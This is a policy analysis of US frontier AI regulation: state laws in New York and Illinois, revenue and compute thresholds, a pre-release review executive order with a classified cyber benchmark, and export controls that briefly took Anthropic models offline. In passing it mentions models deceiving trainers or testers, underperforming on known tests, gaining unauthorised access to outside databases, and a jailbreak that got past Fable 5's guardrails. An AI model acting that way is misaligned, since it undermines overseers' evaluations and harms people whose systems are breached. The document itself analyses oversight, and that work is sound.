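New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced much of the text. The original covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, but the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to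 MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Comparisons written in 2025 therefore describe rules that never took effect.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The table uses the final texts of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

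| | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Same |
| Revenue line for large developers | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year | Same |
| Affiliates | Their revenue counts | Same |
| University exemption | Accredited colleges and universities in New York, for academic AI research; also the Empire AI consortium | None |
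| Audits | None | Yearly, by an independent third party, from 2028 |
| Start date | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

Both states give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Both also require large developers to file a statement naming their main owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Only large developers face civil penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its transparency report therefore breaks the law but faces no such penalty.

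Illinois's audits address part of the complaint about verification. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted versions of its published documents and publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. The auditor assesses whether the company has complied with the law and how well its internal controls work. This is narrower than assessing whether its models are safe, since a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

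New York's university exemption matters little for now, because few universities could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. But in Illinois, a private university that trained such a model could easily count as a large developer. The revenue test includes money from any source, so tuition fees and hospital income could push the university's revenue past $500 million even if it earned nothing from the model.

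Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "substantially harmonized" and a national standard in practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with rules abroad, finds disagreement over key definitions and scope. Both descriptions are accurate for the laws they compare. The three states use the same two cut-offs, while the EU's compute threshold for systemic-risk models is a tenth of theirs and doesn't depend on revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a federal draft also closely follows the three state laws.

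### A start-up with capital but little revenue

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed a different size test in 2026. Its framework and draft bill would cover a developer of very large models if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

The difference matters for a start-up that has raised $5 billion from investors. In 2027 it spends $1.4 billion on AI research, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $60 million from customers. Under the three state laws, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, because money from investors doesn't count as revenue. So in 2028 it won't need a safety framework, an Illinois audit or published risk assessments.

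Anthropic's proposal would cover the start-up because of its research spending, as long as its model counted as very large. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would also cover the company as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2027, which could be at the start of that year. If the company released nothing, it would not have to give the states a basic transparency report, but it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

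California's legislators wanted to spare smaller companies "behind the frontier". This start-up has few customers, but it is at the frontier and has the money to write a framework. The revenue test therefore exempts it, even though the stated reason for the exemption doesn't apply.

Conversely, a phone maker with $30 billion in revenue might train one model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, spend $300 million on AI research and earn nothing from AI. It would be a large frontier developer in all three states, but neither Anthropic's proposal nor Ball and Ramakrishnan's would cover it. Whether that is a gap depends on the law's purpose. The phone maker can easily afford the paperwork, and its model may be as capable as the start-up's, but the company does far less frontier research.

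A threshold based only on AI revenue is hard to apply to companies that sell AI as part of other products. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions can add them up, but one that builds the same model into office software or a search engine has to decide how much of each sale to attribute to AI. If it is near the threshold, it has a reason to choose a low share. Using total revenue avoids this problem but counts income unrelated to AI.

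### The cliff at $500 million

The $500 million test creates a cliff, where a small change in revenue brings a large change in duties. In Illinois from 2028, a frontier developer with $499 million in revenue will have to produce transparency and incident reports. At $501 million, it will also have to produce a framework, risk assessment summaries and quarterly summaries of internal-use assessments, undergo a yearly audit, and pay a share of the state's costs.

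A company near the line could delay some sales until January to avoid these duties for a year. This is unlikely to matter much for a fast-growing company. If its revenue doubles each year, it rises from $400 million to $500 million in about four months, and holding back sales would probably cost more than the audit it delays. A company whose revenue has levelled off just below the line would be more tempted.

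The test's delay is a bigger weakness. Because the laws count revenue from the previous calendar year, a company that has earned $500 million by the end of February 2027 doesn't become a large developer until January 2028. It could release several models in the meantime. Illinois then gives it another 90 days before the audit duty begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would apply sooner because it includes planned spending.

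A company leaves the upper tier if its revenue falls below $500 million in one calendar year. The stricter duties then end the next year, even if its models are still in wide use. Outside checks would be most useful when a company is in financial trouble, because it may be losing security staff and looking for savings. Lawmakers could close this gap by keeping a company in the upper tier for a few years after its revenue falls.

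Neither New York nor Illinois adjusts the figure for inflation. The agencies that administer the two laws can recommend changes in their yearly reports. The first reports are due at the start of 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have given the attorney general rulemaking power, but legislators replaced it with recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

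### Subsidiaries, investors and buyers

The state laws add the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own, so a large company cannot avoid the revenue test by placing its AI research in a subsidiary with no sales. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. If a company with $10 billion in revenue owns a laboratory with none, the laboratory is a large frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model.

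Splitting a training run between two companies may also not exempt them from the rules. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, so officials could treat the two companies as one developer.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect similar attempts to divide research spending among companies, but they argue that courts and regulators already know how to disregard such arrangements. For example, banking regulators test for common control, and labour law can treat connected businesses as a single employer. They also think such a scheme would be easy to notice because so few companies are at the frontier.

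Partnerships without control are harder to handle. A technology giant could own 30% of a start-up, supply its chips and sell its model to customers. Unless those ties amounted to control, the giant's revenue would not count toward the start-up's $500 million threshold. The statutes' definitions don't say what control means, so a close case could end up in court. A research spending test would avoid part of this problem, because the start-up would still have to pay for its chips. But a partner that supplied them free could keep the recorded spending low.

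The laws also apply only to whoever trains a model, so a bank with huge revenue that runs another company's model isn't a frontier developer. New York's definition is especially clear because it requires the developer itself to have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company that buys a finished model without training it also seems to fall outside the definition, although both states require a new disclosure statement when a frontier model changes owners.

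### Foreign developers

The law firm Crowell & Moring concludes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the three state laws apply to any developer whose models people can use in those states, wherever the developer is based. New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The revenue test isn't limited to American sales, so it includes a foreign developer's income at home.

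That income is much harder to determine. A privately owned foreign company may publish no accounts, and New York and Illinois don't require disclosure statements to include revenue, although the agencies may ask for more information. A company that believes it earned less than $500 million won't file the large developer's statement, so in effect it classifies itself, which Bommasani and colleagues warned against.

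A foreign developer that gives away its model weights may also have little revenue, because companies around the world can use the model without paying. A test based on research spending would suit such a developer better in principle, but American officials would then need records of its payroll and chip purchases, which are even harder to obtain than its sales figures. A state might also struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or property in the United States.

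### Small companies and specialised models

Company size is a poor guide to danger when a small team can build a harmful model. A ten-person company that trains a model to design toxins would not be covered by the state laws. It would have too little revenue to be a large developer, it would probably use too little compute to be a frontier developer, and its model wouldn't be a "foundation model". New York and Illinois reserve that term for models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so even a specialised model trained with 10^27 operations would be outside their scope.

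Illinois encourages but doesn't require developers to report critical incidents involving general-purpose models below the compute threshold. That request wouldn't cover the toxin model either.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a company-size rule may be too narrow if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the leading companies. They argue that lawmakers would still need one for the largest developers, which would probably be the first to meet new risks, such as models that deceive the people training them. For everyone else, they admit they have no very good answer. If only a few smaller companies built the risky systems, a separate company-based rule might work. If many people could build or obtain them, governments might consider strict limits on possession and use. Such limits would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident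 about making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to ask the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to define covered models by their dangerous capabilities. That definition could include a small company's model if it were capable enough. But somebody has to test a model before a capability rule can apply to it, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a rule would give developers a reason not to test for dangerous capabilities. A rule based on company size avoids that incentive because it applies regardless of what the developer finds.

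Although the state laws regulate the company, they still leave out some of the models that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to cover. In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer's framework has to cover its frontier models, and the developer owes a transparency report only when it deploys one. If its newest model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, which is below the threshold, it would owe no transparency report on that model, even if the model outperformed an older one above the threshold.

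### Which companies the laws cover

The revenue test makes no practical difference for the biggest technology groups, such as Alphabet and Microsoft. Their coverage depends on whether they have begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring says that only a handful of models currently exceed that threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten. Neither count is a legal finding about a particular company, and developers of closed models seldom publish the compute totals that would show whether they are covered.

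From 1 January 2027, Illinois must publish a list of the large developers that file disclosure statements. The list will show which developers accept that the law covers them, but it will omit any company that wrongly considers itself exempt.

In November 2026, more than a year after the governor signed SB 53, California was still working out which companies the law should cover. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, lists this among the state's early design choices, along with how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort through information about incidents. The report describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, in which companies design their own safety practices and government checks their claims.

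They call the law a critical first step and say California must still strengthen the network of organisations that can evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that can fully automate AI research. They also report that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

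## Scope by government licence or pre-release review

Under the California, New York and Illinois laws, a developer that has published the required documents can release its model without anyone's approval. Under a licensing regime, it has to wait for an official to approve the release. Tests and reports become conditions of that approval, so a developer that skips them can't lawfully release the model. A pre-release review is milder because officials examine the model before the public can use it but have no legal power to stop the release.

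### Who must apply, and who gets a licence

A licensing law must set out which models need a licence and which of those will get one. Suppose a law requires a licence for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and requires the regulator to refuse any model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would not have to pass the nerve agent test, however good it is at chemistry. So licensing needs a scope trigger like any other rule, and a badly chosen trigger does more damage under licensing than under other rules, because harmless models that fall within it also have to wait for a licence.

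Legislators also have to decide what happens if the regulator doesn't answer an application. An understaffed office will let models through unexamined if silence counts as consent after 30 days, and will hold up harmless models if silence counts as refusal. Updates are also hard to license because developers change their models constantly. Requiring a new licence for every change would overwhelm the regulator, but a single permanent licence would let a developer add a dangerous ability the week after approval.

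### Proposals in the US Senate

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for an AI law in September 2023. It proposed that an independent body license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licensed developers would have to register information about their models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The framework set no numerical threshold for "sophisticated", and it would have covered facial recognition models of any size.

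In September 2025 the same senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which does set a threshold and covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these systems would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over materials on request. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill requires developers to take part before release but doesn't require their models to pass. A developer whose model did badly could apparently still release it, so the bill is closer to a compulsory review than to a licence.

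Congress had not required pre-release testing by July 2026, when the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed such a requirement among the options lawmakers might consider. Among other pending bills, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would put oversight of the most advanced models in a civilian-led federal framework, according to Fortune (2026).

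### The case for permission before release

A report that a developer publishes on release day comes too late to prevent harm that begins that day. The developer can later withdraw the model from its API, but a few days of access may be enough for someone to break into a network.

This argument gained a concrete example in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. If the companies that maintain this software get such a model first, they can repair many of the flaws before attackers use a similar model to find them. Victoria Espinel, who heads a trade group for software companies, welcomed a phased approach for this reason, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier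 model prerelease review*.

A head start is less useful against other dangers. Engineers can repair a browser in a month, but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine that quickly. If a model could help someone make a new pathogen, a short review would protect people only if officials could then refuse the release or require safeguards. The case for a licence that officials can refuse is therefore stronger for biological risks than for cyber risks.

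Requiring permission could also ease competitive pressure. A company that delays a model to test it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If both have to wait for the same regulator, neither gains by skipping the tests.

### Delay, favouritism and speech

Delaying a model's release can set its developer back in a fast-moving industry. In May 2026 a draft US order would have given the government 90 days with each new model before release, while some companies wanted 14, as ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reports. For a developer that releases a major model every four months, 90 days is about three-quarters of the time between releases, and 14 days is just over a tenth. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argued that limiting access to the best American models would undercut the president's strategy for winning a global race, according to Axios'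 *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

Large companies can also handle a licensing process more easily than small ones, and they are more likely to take part when officials write the rules. A small company might abandon a model it could have finished, or sell it to a bigger company that already has staff in Washington. The rules would then protect established companies from competition, whether or not anyone intended it.

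Officials could also abuse their discretion over approvals. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, argues that when a company needs only the government's approval to earn revenue, an administration can demand concessions. The first might serve safety, and later ones might restrict what models can write about politics. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that an administration could use a role in choosing early customers against companies it is in conflict with. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and the company had sued.

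In the United States, a licensing law would also face a constitutional challenge. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that make people get official permission before they publish. It isn't settled whether releasing a model counts as publishing. The First Amendment probably protects the algorithms developers write and the text people create with a model, but probably not the weights. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court accepted advance approval only with a short deadline, a prompt decision by a court and the burden of proof on the censor. A licensing law for AI could copy those safeguards, but an unexplained refusal under a secret standard would be much harder to defend.

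### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. An early draft would have made vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that some officials preferred giving the government first access but no power to block a release, and the final order resembles that approach. The order also cut the review from 90 days to 30, which Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes as a compromise between national security officials and opponents of regulation.

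The process starts with a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measure advanced cyber capabilities. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop it and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

The Director of the NSA then decides which models meet that level, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, stresses that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, so it has the skills to judge a hacking tool. It may also have its own interest in the flaws such a tool finds.

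A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". News accounts often wrongly describe this as 30 days before public release. A developer that gave officials access on 1 September might release the model to its partners on 1 October. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does, so public release could come well over 30 days after officials first get access.

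The developer and the government choose those trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, which elsewhere in the order includes rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Mondaq notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing the partners.

Under clause 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licence, but it doesn't take away their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* interprets the clause as ruling out "an FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the US, which is broader than the clause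 supports. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company couldn't sue under clause 3(c) alone.

The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers might decline to take part in the voluntary review, that its criteria might be too narrow and that it might be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about advanced models in federal systems also gives hackers another target.

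### The framework that companies couldn't photograph

On Monday 3 August, a White House official said the administration had completed the voluntary framework by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials showed the final version to invited companies but did not let them scan or photograph it, so even those companies have been working largely from memory.

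Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, reported that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. This excludes open models, and the framework defines neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk". During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testers would then examine a model close to the one customers will use, but the developer would have little time to fix any problems the testers find.

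| Part of the process | Known publicly | Not known publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | It measures advanced cyber capabilities | The tests, which are classified |
| Threshold | The NSA Director decides which models meet it | The level, which is also classified |
| Framework | The outline in the order, plus press reports | The text, which is unpublished but not designated as classified in the order |
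| Trusted partners | Their purpose | The criteria for choosing them |

The threshold is secret because the order makes the benchmarking process classified. The order has no similar provision for the framework, which the White House chose not to publish. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" in an interview with Fortune (2026).

A month later, on 9 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies still didn't know how to approach the government, who would review their models or how officials would define a covered model. One source said the government was in effect telling companies that they would know when they were making a new frontier model. The framework also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cyber risk. Almost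 any definition would cover that model, so the uncertainty matters most to developers whose models are somewhat weaker or strong in only one field.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). On 29 September, the president and six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, which he described as "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates don't show whether the June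 review process is working.

### Is it licensing in practice?

Adam Conner heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the order and what happened in the five weeks after it together created a licence.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both models offline. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a preview for a small group of partners, and said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. Conner concludes that the action against Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every other developer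 and that the programme is voluntary in name only.

People with quite different politics agree with him. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result an involuntary licensing regime in which nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that officials were concocting a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more burdensome than President Biden's rules.

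The administration still calls the framework voluntary, and the order's text supports that description, since no provision penalises a developer for releasing a model without asking. According to Just Security, the order, which cites no statute that would allow a licence, could not lawfully have imposed one, and courts would quickly block an attempt. The GPT-5.6 episode predates the framework, so it is poor evidence of how the framework operates.

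OpenAI's motives are less clear than Conner suggests. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Fear of the same treatment may have encouraged OpenAI to cooperate, but it can't have been the original reason. Altman told employees that the arrangement was not the company's preferred long-term model, and OpenAI said publicly that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

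Accounts of who controlled access to GPT-5.6 differ too. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* describes the partners as customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said it had shared their participation with the government. Telling officials who the customers are gives them less control than asking permission for each one, although the difference may be small for a company under pressure.

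"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what OpenAI experienced between 26 June and 8 July. It had a finished model, the government asked it to hold back, and it launched broadly after officials agreed. But the phrase suggests a known class of applicants and known conditions, and there were neither. The administration seems to have had informal influence over a few companies, backed by the possibility of using other laws against them. In some ways that is worse for developers than an ordinary licence, because a licence applicant can read the conditions and appeal against a refusal. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that American companies can now lose their main products with little warning, under criteria that the public has never seen.

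Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. He objects to one president holding that power in secret. He gives a hypothetical example, which no published rule would prevent, of an administration naming one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other's.

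### Capability as a trigger

The order's most useful idea for other lawmakers may be its use of a hacking-skill test as the trigger. Such a test measures danger more directly than training compute, which predicts it only loosely. A capability trigger would cover a small model that can break into banks and leave out an enormous one that can't. It would also account for gains in ability that training compute misses, such as those from distillation. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers the benchmark a sturdier foundation than compute, which the 2023 Biden order relied on.

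The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows whether a model needs testing until somebody has tested it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that this gives developers a reason not to test. Under the June order, a model becomes covered only if the NSA Director designates it, and the framework relies on developers to come forward. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises companies whose models have significant cyber skills to expect to talk to the government, because the threshold is classified and they can't check it themselves. That advice helps companies that already suspect they are covered, but not those that have never tested their models for hacking skills.

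The usual answer, given by Heim and Koessler, is to use training compute as a cheap first filter and test the models above it. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year and a full safety evaluation costs $1 million, so evaluating them all would cost $100 million. If a compute filter selects 20 models for a $50,000 screening test, screening costs $1 million. If 5 of those models do well enough on the test to need the full evaluation, that adds $5 million, for a total of $6 million. Developers whose models are above the filter have to test them, so they gain nothing by avoiding safety questions.

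The saving carries a risk, because each stage can miss dangerous models. If the filter catches 90% of the dangerous models and the screening test catches 90% of those, only 81% reach the full evaluation. Misses at the filter are more worrying because nobody collects results on the models below it, whereas a regulator can check the screening test by examining a sample of the models that did badly on it. A lawmaker could reduce the problem by adding another route to evaluation, such as letting the regulator call in any model after a credible warning, as the European Commission can.

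Scores also depend on the test conditions. A model may fail a hacking task with one attempt and no tools, then succeed with ten attempts and software for scanning networks. A model that refuses to attack a test system might do so once someone finds a way round its safeguards. The rule therefore has to specify the tools, the time and whether the safeguards are on, or the same model could be covered when one laboratory tests it and exempt when another does.

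Under the reported definition, a covered model must be state of the art as well as risky. A dangerous model can therefore escape review once rivals are far enough ahead, as it can when models are ranked by compute. That is tolerable for cyber risk if defenders have fixed most of the relevant flaws by then, but this justification does not apply to biological risk.

### A secret threshold

The administration has withheld much more than test material. Keeping some of that material secret is reasonable, because developers could train a model to underperform on known questions and a detailed set of hacking tasks might be useful to criminals. These reasons don't apply to the other information it has withheld.

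A developer that doesn't know the threshold may hold back a harmless model, or commit to a launch date and then find that the model needs a review. Classification also gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow its review without public notice or consultation (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Outsiders can't tell whether a company has skipped a review, or whether officials have treated two similar models alike. The EU's criteria, by contrast, are public (Cooley, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, 2026), so a developer can estimate whether its model is covered and a critic can argue that the threshold is in the wrong place.

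Secrecy also strengthens the objection about incumbents. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that only big companies have read the rules, that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published. According to Semafor, companies that missed the briefing may not volunteer for a review they know little about, and officials are least likely to have already seen models from unfamiliar companies.

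A government could publish the kinds of attack it tests for, a general description of the threshold, the timetable and how to appeal, while keeping the actual tasks classified. Driving tests work in a similar way. Everyone can read what a driver has to be able to do and what counts as failing, but the candidate doesn't see the route in advance.

### A threshold for cyber risk alone

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would not meet the order's threshold even if it was excellent at designing pathogens or good at deceiving its testers. The reported framework refers more broadly to national security risks but does not define them, so people outside the process cannot tell whether it adds biology or only restates the order.

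The gap may be small for the largest general-purpose models, because a model that leads in one difficult field often does well in others, and officials with 30 days' access could look beyond cyber risk if they chose. It is much bigger for specialised models, since a biological design tool, for example, might be unable to write code.

A government can more easily start with cyber risk, because testers can have a model attack a copy of a real network and see whether it gets in. They can't safely check whether a model's instructions produce a working pathogen, so they have to rely on written questions and partial laboratory tasks. A lawmaker who wants broader coverage would need to set a separate threshold for each danger and require a review of any model that crosses at least one. If the scores were averaged, a model that is skilled with pathogens but weak at hacking could fall below the threshold.

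## Scope by export

Developers face no penalty for ignoring the review that President Trump's order set up on 2 June 2026. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models under export controls, which do carry penalties.

An export control requires a licence to send certain goods, software or technical information to certain foreigners. The main US rules for products with both civilian and military uses are the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

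### What an export control asks

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. BIS gives each sensitive item a code on a control list, and the code helps determine which countries require a licence. Exports to some recipients require a licence wherever the recipient is. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that before BIS tightened its rules in November 2026, a US company needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. For example, a US company needed a licence to sell the chips to a Chinese company's French subsidiary, but not to a French hospital.

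The law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". If an AI company lets a Canadian engineer in San Francisco copy controlled model weights, that counts as exporting them to Canada. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not considered foreign persons.

None of these questions is about whether the item endangers people at home. Governments still use export controls on dangerous technology because they already have the power to do so. Congress has passed no law on licensing AI models, but BIS can send an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they don't have to approve these letters, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House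 committee in July 2026 (S&P Global, 2026). Export controls are also aimed at foreign adversaries, so an administration that opposes licensing AI at home can use them without openly changing its position.

### The control on model weights

On 13 January 2025, before anyone used a private letter, the Biden administration's BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule. This general rule restricted exports of advanced chips and added model weights to the control list under the code ECCN 4E091.

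The new entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights to any country, and BIS would by default refuse licences for destinations outside a short list. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company had trained on American chips.

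BIS exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models built on published weights, unless the developer had added more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. Any closed model trained with less compute than the open model trained with the most compute was also exempt.

That last exemption meant the threshold could rise without a change to the rule. Suppose a closed model was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and the largest open model with 10^26. Exporting the closed model requires a licence. If another developer then publishes the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the closed model no longer needs one. This makes sense if foreigners can now download an equally good model. But the rule compared operations instead of abilities, so one inefficiently trained open model could have exempted several better closed ones.

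BIS didn't believe that any existing model met the criteria when it issued the rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that announcement a rescission, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, when it also removed ECCN 4E091. So during the dispute of June 2026, the United States had a published control on model weights that it did not enforce. Even if enforced, the control would not have covered a foreigner asking a chatbot a question, because doing so does not transfer the weights.

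### Eighteen days in June

In April 2026 Anthropic shared Mythos with a limited group. In early June it released Fable 5, a public version with guardrails that stop it from answering certain questions about cybersecurity and biology, according to Fortune (2026).

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for breaches.

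Americans in the United States could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic couldn't reliably tell them apart from other users, so it disabled the models for all customers that day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company's other models stayed available.

Allied governments lost access too. The UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating the two models when they went offline, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The order was meant to reduce the danger from these models, but it also interrupted an evaluation of that danger.

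On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a list of questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which tests the decision relied on, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction removed.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later, the administration lifted the limits on both models, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

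### The government's grounds and Anthropic's objection

The first letter cited legal powers but gave no reason for using them. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identify two grounds. One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation for items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The lawyers think the models' reported hacking skills give the concern about military intelligence a factual basis, but they know of no precedent for using that regulation to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

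The reported cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's guardrails. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), an Amazon researcher found one in Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the chief executive's involvement. He told the House committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for assessing models.

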